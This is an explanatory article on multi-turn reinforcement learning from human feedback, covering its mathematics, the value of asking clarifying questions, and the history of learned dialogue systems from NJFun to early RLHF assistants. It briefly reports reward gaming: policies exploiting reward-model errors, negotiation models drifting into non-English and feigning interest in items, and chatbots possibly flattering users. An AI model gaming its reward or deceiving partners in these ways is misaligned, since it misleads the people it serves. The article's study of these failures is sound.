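# Multi-turn and conversation-level reinforcement learning from human feedback

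## What changes when the unit of training is a conversation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce more responses like the ones people chose. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of several stages in current practice, alongside training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check.

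A turn is one message by one party, and an assistant turn is one complete response. Standard, single-turn RLHF rewards one response to a fixed conversation history and ignores whatever follows. Multi-turn RLHF rewards a response for its effect on the rest of the conversation. This changes the mathematical problem, the data needed for training, and sometimes which reply counts as good.

### How RLHF trains a single response

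OpenAI's InstructGPT models gave the recipe its familiar form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI used each ranking to form pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It trained a reward model on these pairs, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. In the last step, OpenAI used that number as the reward for reinforcement learning.

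The link between pairs and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one. With a gap of 1, they prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training the reward model minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

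The model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The aim is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $D$ is a collection of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. It grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets its price. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy free to chase its score will find the places where it is wrong. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, note that without the penalty the text loses coherence.

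A policy gradient does the actual adjusting. Write $R(x,y)$ for the whole bracket above, the reward less the penalty. The update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. The factor in front gives the sign and size of the step. The baseline $b$ is a typical reward, such as the average over other responses to the same prompt. The algorithm samples a response, scores it, and raises its probability if the reward is above the baseline or lowers it if the reward is below. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, adds a learned estimate of the expected reward and a cap on how far one update can move the policy.

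The InstructGPT paper calls its training setup a "bandit environment". The environment presents a prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode, so the model makes one decision per episode. The name comes from slot machines. In a contextual bandit, a player looks at some context, pulls one of several levers and collects the payout, and the next round starts afresh. Here the prompt is the context and each possible response is a lever. The response does not determine the next prompt, which Lambert notes as a difference from ordinary reinforcement learning.

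The prompt may itself be a long dialogue. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of handling multi-turn data, which is to treat everything before the last assistant turn as one long context and optimise only that last turn. Training this way is still a bandit problem, even when the data includes thousands of conversations.

### The conversation as a decision process

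The standard tool for decisions that have consequences for later decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the user opens with $x_1$, the assistant replies with $y_1$, the user answers with $x_2$, and so on for $H$ assistant turns. The pieces are then

$$s_h = (x_1, y_1, \dots, y_{h-1}, x_h), \qquad y_h \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_h), \qquad x_{h+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$$

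The state $s_h$ is the transcript so far, and the action $y_h$ is a whole response. The transition is the user's reply, drawn from a distribution $T$, and the new state is the old transcript with the response and reply added. After the last turn, the finished transcript receives a single reward $r(s_{H+1})$. When $H = 1$, the problem reduces to the bandit setting. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) define the single-turn case this way in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*.

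*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) lets the conversation stop when the user leaves or the problem is solved, and allows a reward after every exchange. Lang and colleagues argue for judging the conversation as a whole, because only then is it clear whether it reached its goal. In their example, a seller's opening price seems too high and looks like a mistake when that message is judged alone, but it may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

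The user's reply $x_{h+1}$ is random because the assistant does not control the user. Two people can send the same opening message, receive the same answer and reply differently because they want different things or have different amounts of patience. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) lists this randomness as one of two difficulties in planning a conversation. The other is that each response changes which rewards can still be obtained. Some researchers model the user's unstated intent as a hidden part of the state. Leaving it out is also valid, because $T$ then averages over the intents that fit what the user has written so far.

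Randomness has a practical cost. A good response can precede a failed conversation and a bad one can precede a success, so one outcome is weak evidence about any one turn. The policy gradient shows where else the user enters. The log-probability of an entire conversation splits into three parts:

$$\log p_\theta = \log \rho(x_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid s_h) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \log T(x_{h+1} \mid s_h, y_h)$$

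where $\rho$ is the distribution of opening messages. Only the middle sum depends on $\theta$, so the user's part disappears from the gradient, and nobody needs a formula for how people reply. But the user stays in the expectation. The algorithm has to average over conversations in which somebody answered, and that somebody is either a person or, far more often, a user simulator, a program that plays the user. The KL penalty carries over more easily. Lang and colleagues prove that the penalty on whole conversations equals the expected sum of the penalties at each turn.

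The same distinction applies to tests. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates static evaluation, in which the history or the next message is fixed in advance, from interactive evaluation, in which the next message depends on what the model wrote. It classifies MT-Bench, a widely used set of 80 two-turn dialogues, as largely static. A high MT-Bench score shows that a model can understand a dialogue, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can guide how one develops.

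### Tokens or whole responses as actions

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, so we can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Within a single response this adds little, because the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this absence of unknown dynamics as the main appeal of the bandit view, which treats the whole response as one action. In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests on Llama and Pythia models, plain policy-gradient training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They concluded that modelling partial responses is unnecessary when only the full response earns a reward.

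That result concerns single responses from models that were already competent, and it does not necessarily hold for conversations. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of multi-turn tasks that uses tokens as actions, includes a task in which the policy writes a car dealer's lines and the environment supplies the buyer's. Transitions are deterministic while the policy is writing the dealer's lines, but the policy does not choose the buyer's reply, which may contain new information.

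A conversation can be modeled as a sequence of decisions about whole replies or about individual tokens. Both descriptions assign the same probability to the same text, since the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, but they differ in the number of decisions. Ten replies of 200 tokens each are ten decisions at the turn level and 2,000 at the token level. Having fewer decisions keeps credit assignment (working out which decisions were responsible for the outcome) manageable, but turn-level methods can't credit a good sentence separately from a bad one in the same reply. Token-level methods can in principle, but they need a trustworthy estimate of the reward at every token.

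### Value, Q-value and advantage

A few quantities recur in almost every algorithm for this problem. The value of a state is the reward that the policy can expect from there on. The Q-value is the same expectation after a particular response, and the advantage is the difference:

$$V^\pi(s_h) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_{H+1}) \mid s_h\big], \qquad Q^\pi(s_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_{H+1}) \mid s_h, y_h\big], \qquad A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$$

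The value is the average of the Q-values over the responses the policy might give, so a positive advantage means a response is better than the policy's average at that point. In the update for conversations, each response's advantage replaces $R - b$ from the single-turn formula.

A Q-value can't be observed directly, and the simplest way to estimate one is a rollout, in which the model gives the response, finishes the conversation with the user (or the simulator), and receives a score for the result. One rollout gives a noisy but unbiased estimate, and averaging several reduces the noise. Rollouts are convenient with language models because feeding in the transcript up to any point restarts the conversation from there. A simulated user can be restarted the same way, but a real person can't.

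On-policy data are conversations produced by the current policy. Offline data are conversations recorded earlier, with other models or with people. They are cheaper and can come from real users, but their histories differ from those the new model's own replies will create. This mismatch is called covariate shift.

### Asking or guessing

Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a weekend in Georgia, and the country and the American state are equally likely. The assistant can pick one and write the list, or it can ask which one the user means. Let the reward be 1 if the user ends up with the right list, minus 0.1 for each extra message the user has to write.

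Suppose the assistant guesses and is right half the time, receiving a reward of 1. The other half of the time, the user has to write back, which lowers the reward by 0.1, and the assistant then recovers with probability 0.4. If it asks a clarifying question instead, the user sends one extra message and the assistant succeeds with probability 0.95.

$$Q(\text{guess}) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.4 - 0.1) = 0.65$$

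$$Q(\text{ask}) = 0.95 - 0.1 = 0.85$$

A policy that guesses nine times out of ten has a value of 0.67 here. Asking has an advantage of 0.18 and guessing has an advantage of −0.02, so a policy-gradient update makes asking more likely.

A rater who sees only the next message might compare a finished packing list with a clarifying question. If the rater credits only what each message delivers, the list scores 0.5 on average and the question scores 0. A rater who happens to have the same Georgia in mind as the list gives it full marks. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this is why assistants so often presume an interpretation. Lang and colleagues similarly argue that a rater can hardly know which reply is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the assistant does next. More careful raters would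 not help much, because the information they lack does not exist yet when they rate the replies.

An assistant should still guess when one meaning is likely enough. Let $p$ be the probability of the likelier meaning. Guessing is then worth $p + 0.3(1-p)$, or $0.3 + 0.7p$, which exceeds the 0.85 from asking once $p$ is above about 0.79. If four out of five people who write this request mean the American state, the assistant should write the list for the state. At even odds, guessing is worth as much as asking if the chance of recovery rises from 0.4 to 0.8, or if the penalty for an extra message rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

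Decision theorists call this comparison the value of information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces its use in interactive software to Eric Horvitz's principles for systems in which both the person and the program can take the initiative. The formula in *Value of Information* (2026) takes the value of acting after an answer, then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. For the packing list at even odds, this gives $0.95 - 0.65 - 0.1 = 0.2$. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) adds that uncertainty matters most when a mistake would be serious. An assistant that asks whenever its uncertainty crosses a fixed threshold will misjudge when to ask, because the threshold doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

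Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that lists the user's possible intents before each reply, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if asking has a higher expected value than replying without asking. On a household planning benchmark with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' hidden preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. On ambiguous factual questions, they compared conversations that ended with the assistant's answer with conversations in which the simulated user could correct it. Of the methods compared on Llama-3.1-8B, only theirs needed fewer total clarifications (questions plus corrections) when the user could make corrections than when the conversation ended with the answer.

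They also point out that methods for training models to ask questions usually assume the conversation ends when the assistant commits to an answer. In the Georgia example, this means the assistant can't recover from a wrong guess, so a guess is worth only $p$ and the break-even point rises from 79% to 85%. When $p$ is between those values, a model trained this way would learn to ask a question even though its users would be better off without it.

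## Reinforcement learning in dialogue systems before large language models, 1997–2021

In the telephone information services of the 1990s, a speech recogniser turned a caller's speech into a string of words that might be wrong. A component called the dialogue manager then had to accept the string, check it with the caller or ask again. Designers decided by hand which of these it should do and when. As Singh, Litman and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002), designers would build different versions of a system, record people using each one and compare the results. This was expensive, so each experiment covered only a handful of versions.

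Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert proposed in 1997 that a program could search for a dialogue strategy. Their fuller account, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), treats dialogue design as an optimisation problem. The designer writes an objective that combines whatever matters in the application, such as call length and whether the caller got the right information. The paper describes dialogue as a sequence of decisions, with a state space, an action set and a strategy. With some further assumptions about transitions and costs, this is a Markov decision process.

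The actions were dialogue acts, abstract moves such as "ask for the destination" or "confirm the date" that templates turned into speech. The state recorded which pieces of information the system had collected so far. Compressing a conversation this way assumes that two calls in the same state have the same prospects, however they got there, an assumption that a full transcript doesn't need. Levin and her colleagues fixed very little in advance, and their learner could even choose to say goodbye in the opening state. Their callers were simulated; real ones would have had little patience for such experiments.

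### NJFun and its real callers

NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, was an attempt to learn from people. It collected an activity, a place and a time of day from the caller, then searched a database. Singh and colleagues set the obvious decisions by hand but left open how to ask for information and whether to confirm an item or move on. "How may I help you?" lets the caller give everything at once, while asking for an activity name narrows the reply and makes it easier to recognise.

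The state had seven features: whether the system had greeted the caller, which item it was working on, the recogniser's confidence (or how the caller had answered a confirmation question), whether the system had a value for the item, how many times it had asked, which recognition grammar it had used, and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. Only 62 combinations could occur. In 42 of them the system had two options, which gives $2^{42}$ possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion.

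For training, 54 AT&T employees phoned NJFun with six set tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that opened in the morning. Wherever the system had a choice, it picked at random, and the designers had worded the prompts so that any sequence of choices made sense to the caller. The calls produced 311 complete dialogues. Each dialogue received a reward of +1 if the final database query matched the task on all three items and −1 otherwise, with no reward before the end.

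From these calls Singh and colleagues built a small model of the callers by counting. The estimated probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ was the number of times that had happened, divided by the number of times the system had taken $a$ in $s$. They then solved

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

by starting from arbitrary Q-values and applying the equation repeatedly until they stopped changing. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. It opened with the broad question, became more restrictive when it had to ask again, and confirmed mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low. The exact cut-off for confirming differed from item to item, a distinction that a designer would have had trouble setting by hand.

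A further 21 employees tried the learned policy in 124 dialogues. Task completion, which the policy was rewarded for, rose from 52% to 64% (p = 0.059), just short of the usual threshold for significance. A measure that gave partial credit for incomplete queries did improve significantly. Callers' ratings did not change significantly. Their average rating of whether they would use NJFun regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72 out of 5, a difference well within chance.

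The change in task completion also varied with the caller's experience. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on a person's third to sixth tasks and fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though the drop was not significant. NJFun had no state feature for the caller's experience, so it learned one policy for everyone, mostly from calls by people who already knew the system.

The random training policy is easy to beat, so Singh and colleagues also compared the learned policy with five fixed ones that designers might have chosen. They estimated each policy's reward by averaging the rewards of the training dialogues that happened to follow it throughout. The learned policy had the highest average, but its lead over the best fixed policy, which always asked open questions and always confirmed, could have been due to chance. Only 12 of the 311 training dialogues had followed the learned policy throughout.

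One reason to discount this comparison is that the learned policy earned an average reward of 0.274 with new callers, on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas the model built from the training calls had predicted 0.534. The new callers may have differed from the old ones, but some shortfall is expected. Choosing the best of trillions of policies on 311 dialogues favours policies that were lucky in those dialogues, and that luck does not carry over to new callers. The same error becomes much worse when a system learns only from old recordings and has thousands of possible actions.

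### Keeping several interpretations alive

NJFun stored one value for each item. If the recogniser returned "Morristown" when the caller had said "Lambertville", NJFun stored "Morristown" and a confidence level, with no record of "Lambertville". Such mistakes were common, with word error rates of 15% to 30% in places like public spaces and cars, according to *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013).

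Jason Williams and Steve Young, at Cambridge, were among the researchers who answered this with partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In a POMDP the true state, which includes what the caller wants, is hidden. The recogniser's output $o$ is a noisy observation of it. The system keeps a belief $b$, a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each turn:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \eta\, P(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

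The sum predicts which states the conversation could be in after the system's last action. The factor in front of it weights each state by how well it explains the new observation, and $\eta$ rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose there are three towns, Lambertville, Morristown and Stanhope, and all are equally likely at first. The recogniser returns the right town 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. The caller says "Lambertville" and the recogniser returns "Morristown". Since the caller's goal doesn't change, the sum simply reproduces the old belief, and the new one is 0.15 for Lambertville, 0.70 for Morristown and 0.15 for Stanhope. The system asks again, the caller repeats "Lambertville", and this time the recogniser gets it right:

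$$\text{Lambertville: } 0.70 \times 0.15 = 0.105 \qquad \text{Morristown: } 0.15 \times 0.70 = 0.105 \qquad \text{Stanhope: } 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.0225$$

Dividing by their total, 0.2325, gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A system that relied only on its latest input would now search for Lambertville, while one that relied only on its first would stay with Morristown. In the belief, the two towns are equally probable, so another question is worth asking for the same reason as in the packing-list example. If the recogniser returns "Lambertville" once more, that town's probability rises to 0.79. Young and colleagues count this among the method's attractions, because repeating an answer helps the caller and no single error does lasting damage.

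The policy chooses its action based on the whole belief (the probabilities of all possible interpretations), so the system doesn't need separate error-recovery routines. When a caller objects, the probability of the leading interpretation falls and the system continues with another.

Early versions worked only on toy problems. According to Young and colleagues, even a moderately sized system can have more than $10^{10}$ states, and as many actions and observations, so nobody could carry out the update above directly. Researchers therefore split the state into the user's goal, the user's latest utterance and the history of the dialogue. They then used smaller models for each part of the problem: how the recogniser errs, what a user with a given goal would say after a given system act, how goals change, and what the system should remember. In *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog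 Management*, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues also grouped goals that the conversation had not yet distinguished. A caller who has only asked for a hotel belongs to one large group, which splits when the caller mentions an area. They also mapped the full belief to a much smaller summary and learned the policy from that summary.

### Training on simulated callers

These policies needed far more conversations than volunteers would supply. Researchers usually fitted a user simulator to a few hundred recorded dialogues and trained the dialogue manager on it. The simulator and the manager exchanged dialogue acts, so training didn't require generating or recognising speech. Researchers then usually tested the policy on the same simulator and found that it beat hand-written strategies.

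In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues tested how changing the user simulator affects strategy learning. They built three simulators from 697 recorded calls that 97 people made to flight, hotel and car-rental booking systems. The simplest, a bigram model, chose the user's reply based on how often each reply had followed each system act. The second, by Levin and her colleagues, allowed only sensible pairings, such as a request for a city and an answer naming one. The third, by Olivier Pietquin, added a simple representation of the user's goal, memory and satisfaction.

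The system had to fill four slots for a flight, which were origin, destination, date and time. Each slot was unknown, known or confirmed, which makes $3^4 = 81$ states. In each turn the system could request, implicitly confirm, explicitly confirm or ignore each slot, and there were 256 actions including hanging up. The reward was 20 points for a completed booking, minus one point for every system action. With each simulator, Schatzmann and colleagues ran 100,000 cycles of Q-learning, which moves the Q-value of an action slightly towards the reward just received plus the best Q-value available in the next state.

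For testing, they used a slightly different score that gave credit for partial success. The strategy learned from the bigram model scored 129.9 on its own simulator, against 108.2 for the best hand-written system, but 62.9 on Pietquin's simulator. It had learned to repeat back what it had understood and wait, because some reply usually followed in the bigram model. Pietquin's simulated users tended to stay silent when the repeated details were correct, so the strategy repeatedly wasted turns. Strategies learned from the two better simulators showed no similar drop when tested on the bigram model.

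All three strategies began by asking for all four slots at once. On average they requested over 90% of the unknown slots in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Real callers asked four questions at once would probably answer some of them, confuse the recogniser or hang up. None of the simulators reproduced these problems, so testing a strategy on a different simulator could not expose the flaw. Schatzmann and colleagues therefore also checked whether real recorded calls went better when the system had acted more like the learned strategy. The correlation was 0.28 for the strategy from Pietquin's simulator and 0.16 for the bigram one. This evidence comes from real people, but it is weak because none of the recorded callers had spoken to a system using either strategy.

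Bigram users could also contradict themselves, since each reply depended only on the system's last act. In 2007, Schatzmann, Young and others introduced the agenda-based simulator, which addresses this by giving the simulated user a goal and a stack of things still to say. The goal might be to find a cheap bar in the centre of town and get its phone number. The stack would then start with acts for stating the type of place, the price and the area, asking for the number, and saying goodbye. If the system asks about price, a rule moves the answer to the top. If the system repeats the area wrongly, a correction goes on top. The simulator then takes one or more acts off the top, choosing the number at random, so some simulated users are talkative and others terse. A separate error model corrupts the acts on their way to the dialogue manager, as a speech recogniser would.

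The stack keeps a simulated user consistent through a long conversation and needs little data, but the designer still has to estimate from data, or guess, how cooperative and patient real callers are. A 2006 survey by Schatzmann and others distinguishes between judging a simulator by how accurately it reproduces what people do and judging it by how useful it is for learning a strategy. The 2005 experiment supports the second test, provided that something other than the simulator does the scoring.

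### When neural networks began to write the words

By the middle of the 2010s, a neural network could take a conversation as input and generate the next line word by word, without templates or dialogue acts. These networks learned from recorded dialogue to produce likely replies, so they favored the most common ones. "I don't know" is an acceptable reply to almost anything, and the networks produced it often, which stalled the conversation.

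In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Jiwei Li and colleagues tried to train a dialogue model to account for how its replies would affect later turns. The state was the last two turns, which a recurrent network turned into a vector, and the action was a complete utterance. Two copies of the model talked to each other during training, so the model also played the user. Starting from random words would not have worked, so both copies began with a policy trained on human dialogue. Li's thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), explains that the team borrowed this approach from the Go program AlphaGo.

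Nobody rated the conversations during training. Li and colleagues wrote the reward by hand, as a weighted sum of three terms. The most original one measures how easy an utterance $a$ is to answer, using a list $S$ of dull replies:

$$r_{\text{ease}}(a) = -\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{|s|} \log p(s \mid a)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the imitation-trained network assigns to a dull reply $s$, and $|s|$ is its length in words. Suppose the list contains only "I don't know", and the average log-probability of its words is −1 after one utterance and −4 after another. The first utterance scores 1 and the second scores 4, because the dull reply is less likely to follow the second. Another term penalises a speaker whose consecutive turns are too similar. The last term rewards coherence, measured by how well the utterance fits the preceding turns and how well those turns could be predicted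 from it. Without this term, ungrammatical or irrelevant utterances could score highly on the other two.

Human judges preferred the resulting model mainly when they saw whole simulated conversations. Its advantage over the best imitation-trained model was slight on single replies, which is consistent with a reward that looks ahead. The reward penalized a speaker for repeating itself in consecutive turns, but not for alternating between two different remarks. Some generated conversations fell into such cycles, which the model could not detect because its state included only two turns.

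In negotiation, a dialogue system can be rewarded for the deal it reaches, so researchers don't have to define what makes a conversation good. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues collected negotiations between pairs of people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework. Each pair had to divide a set of books, hats and balls, and each player knew only what the items were worth to them. The model's state was its own item values and the transcript so far, its actions were words, and its reward was the total value of the items it received. If the players failed to agree, both scored zero.

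Lewis and colleagues trained a model to imitate human negotiators and then had it practise against a copy of itself. When both copies learned from the reward, their language drifted away from English, because the reward depended on how the items were divided and did not require it. If the two copies came to associate a garbled string with a particular offer, the string worked as well as a sentence, though a human partner would not understand it.

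Lewis and colleagues addressed this in two ways. They froze one copy of the model after imitation training, so that the learner had to be intelligible to a partner trained only on human negotiations. They also interrupted reinforcement learning at intervals with imitation updates on the human sessions, which pulled the learner's wording back toward human language. For planning, the model could draft several replies before speaking, simulate the rest of the negotiation for each, and pick the one with the highest average score. That average is a Q-value estimated by rollouts, as defined earlier, but used here during the conversation.

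Training for points and planning for points both improved the bargaining considerably. The models learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them and concede it later. Against people, though, the harder bargaining led to more failed negotiations, because a person can walk away in annoyance and the frozen copy only weakly imitated that response. Like the over-cooperative caller of 2005, the frozen copy was too easy a partner, although the system now wrote its own sentences.

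### Moving the decision back up to the utterance

Part of the problem came from rewarding individual words. When a negotiation ends well, a word-level policy gradient makes every word the system used more likely, including function words as well as the offer that led to the good result. Updates that improve the bargaining therefore also disturb the grammar.

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, separated what to say from how to word it. They put a hidden variable $z$ between the conversation and the reply. One network picks $z$ from the context $c$, and a second writes the reply $x$ from $z$:

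$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_{z} p_\theta(z \mid c)\; p_\phi(x \mid z)$$

The formula shows the case where $z$ is discrete. Zhao and colleagues also tried continuous variables, for which the sum becomes an integral. Both networks are first trained on human dialogues, and the values of $z$ come to represent different kinds of reply without anyone labelling them, so they are in effect learned dialogue acts. Reinforcement learning then updates only $\theta$, the parameters of the network that chooses $z$. The model now makes one decision per reply, and the network that generates the English text stays unchanged.

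Zhao and colleagues tested latent actions on the Deal or No Deal task, with the final points as reward and an imitation-trained model as the partner. They also tested them on MultiWoz, a collection of conversations between people about hotels, restaurants and travel, with a reward for completing the customer's task. Latent actions outperformed word-level policy gradients on both. The MultiWoz result is weaker evidence about conversation because the customer's lines came from the recorded conversations and did not change when the model's replies did.

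Abdelrhman Saleh and colleagues applied a similar idea to open-ended chat in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019). They started with a variational hierarchical model, a network whose upper level tracks the conversation and samples a vector for each utterance, and whose lower level turns that vector into words. They trained the model in conversations with itself, using policy gradients to adjust the choice of vector. The state was the conversation so far. Chat has no final score, so the rewards were again hand-made, including terms that encouraged positive sentiment and penalised repetition and toxic language. Human raters preferred the result to other dialogue models of the time. ArCHer (2024) returned to two-level training with large language models.

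### Learning from recordings of real people

Conversations between copies of a model are easy to generate, but they can teach only what the copies already do. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) returned to conversations with people in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put chatbots online, recorded the conversations and trained new policies on the recordings without further contact with users. Users could also rate the chatbots, but ratings take effort and are hard to collect in large numbers, so Jaques and colleagues based the reward mainly on what users typed. A cheerful reply, a written laugh, a long answer or a longer conversation all raised the reward. They could define such signals after collecting the conversations and train a separate policy for each from the same recordings.

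The state was the conversation up to the current word, and the action was the next word, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. A ten-word reply can therefore take about $10^{43}$ forms, compared with 256 possible actions in the flight-booking experiment. The recordings cover almost none of these replies, which is NJFun's problem on a different scale. Q-learning takes the maximum estimated Q-value over all possible next words. The estimates are guesses for words that never followed a given context in the data, and taking the maximum selects guesses that are too high. A system in live use would try such a word, do badly and correct the estimate. A system that learns from a fixed set of recordings cannot make this correction, so the update spreads the error to earlier words.

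As a first defence, Jaques and colleagues computed each target Q-value several times with different parts of the network switched off at random, and kept a low estimate. The estimates disagree where the network is uncertain, so keeping a low one is cautious. As a second defence, they started from a model trained on ordinary dialogue and subtracted a KL penalty at every word, the same penalty that RLHF later used.

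Suppose only two replies are possible, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward estimate for the second is higher by 1. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward estimate, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The second reply's probability rises only to 0.15 at $\beta = 2$ but reaches 0.45 at $\beta = 0.5$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the reply is practically certain. A high $\beta$ therefore limits the damage if the reward estimate is an artefact of missing data, but it also limits the improvement if the estimate is right.

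Jaques and colleagues then tested the new policies in online chats with people and reported significant improvements over earlier methods for learning from fixed data. This test is better evidence than a score on the recordings or on a simulator because it used new conversations with new users. It can't establish that laughter and long replies are the right things to optimize for, since a chatbot might also get both by flattering its users.

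### What carried over to language models

Researchers kept the safeguards against degenerate language when they moved to large language models. Lewis and colleagues had interleaved imitation with reinforcement learning, and Jaques and colleagues had used a KL penalty, which InstructGPT's training also uses. Researchers still use rollouts and user simulators, and now usually build the simulators from language models. Critics still ask, as Schatzmann and colleagues did in 2005, whether a policy has learned to help users or to suit one simulator. Reward models trained on human comparisons mostly replaced hand-made rewards.

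The small state spaces of early dialogue systems did not carry over to large language models. NJFun could learn from 311 calls because those calls kept returning to the same 62 states, so it could count what happened in each. When the state is a full transcript, almost every state occurs only once, and learning depends on a network's ability to generalise from similar ones. The explicit belief about the user's goal was also lost. A language model may represent several readings of a request internally, but standard training gives designers no list of probabilities to inspect and no threshold to set for when the system should check with the user.

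With language models, asking a clarifying question was also no longer a separate action. In NJFun, every choice about confirming had two options, and random exploration tried both. For example, it tried the two ways of opening a call 155 and 156 times. A language model can write an astronomical number of strings, and training tries a clarifying question only as often as the starting model writes one. If that is once in a thousand responses, a batch of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing no question, which leaves the algorithm none to reinforce.

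## How RLHF came to train one response at a time, and what happened to clarifying questions

Anthropic collected the data for its first RLHF assistants in conversations, then trained the assistants one reply at a time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Crowdworkers asked a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, for help with any text-based task they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of each pair. A conversation typically gave about four comparisons.

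For training, Bai and colleagues split the conversations up, using everything before each pair of replies as a prompt. They then followed the standard recipe, training a reward model on the workers' choices and the policy on one new reply per prompt. Nobody answered the new reply, so the policy got no reward for asking a question that would have improved a later turn.

Later methods kept the format. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, trains its initial helpful models in the same way. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but trains on them without a separate reward model. *STaR-GATE* (2024) groups DPO with RLHF as a way of optimising single-turn responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still takes its RLHF prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data. It does not use the workers' choices during training, and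 a newer reward model scores the policy's responses instead.

### Why training stopped at one reply

A preference between two replies to the same conversation history must come from the replies, because both answer the same request from the same person. Two whole conversations soon differ in what the user wrote as well. Comparing them also yields only one label from two conversations, whereas Anthropic got about four labels from each conversation by comparing replies. Even comparing replies, the easier judgment, produced noisy labels, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

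Leaving the user out of training saved even more human work. Bai and colleagues trained on 137,000 prompts from the collected conversations and 369,000 that a language model wrote after seeing about ten examples. Having a person answer each new reply just once would have taken 506,000 messages. The reward model also predicted workers' choices almost as well late in a conversation as at the start, so that measurement gave no sign of a problem with dialogue. But it tested only whether the model could predict a choice, not whether the choice had led to a good outcome.

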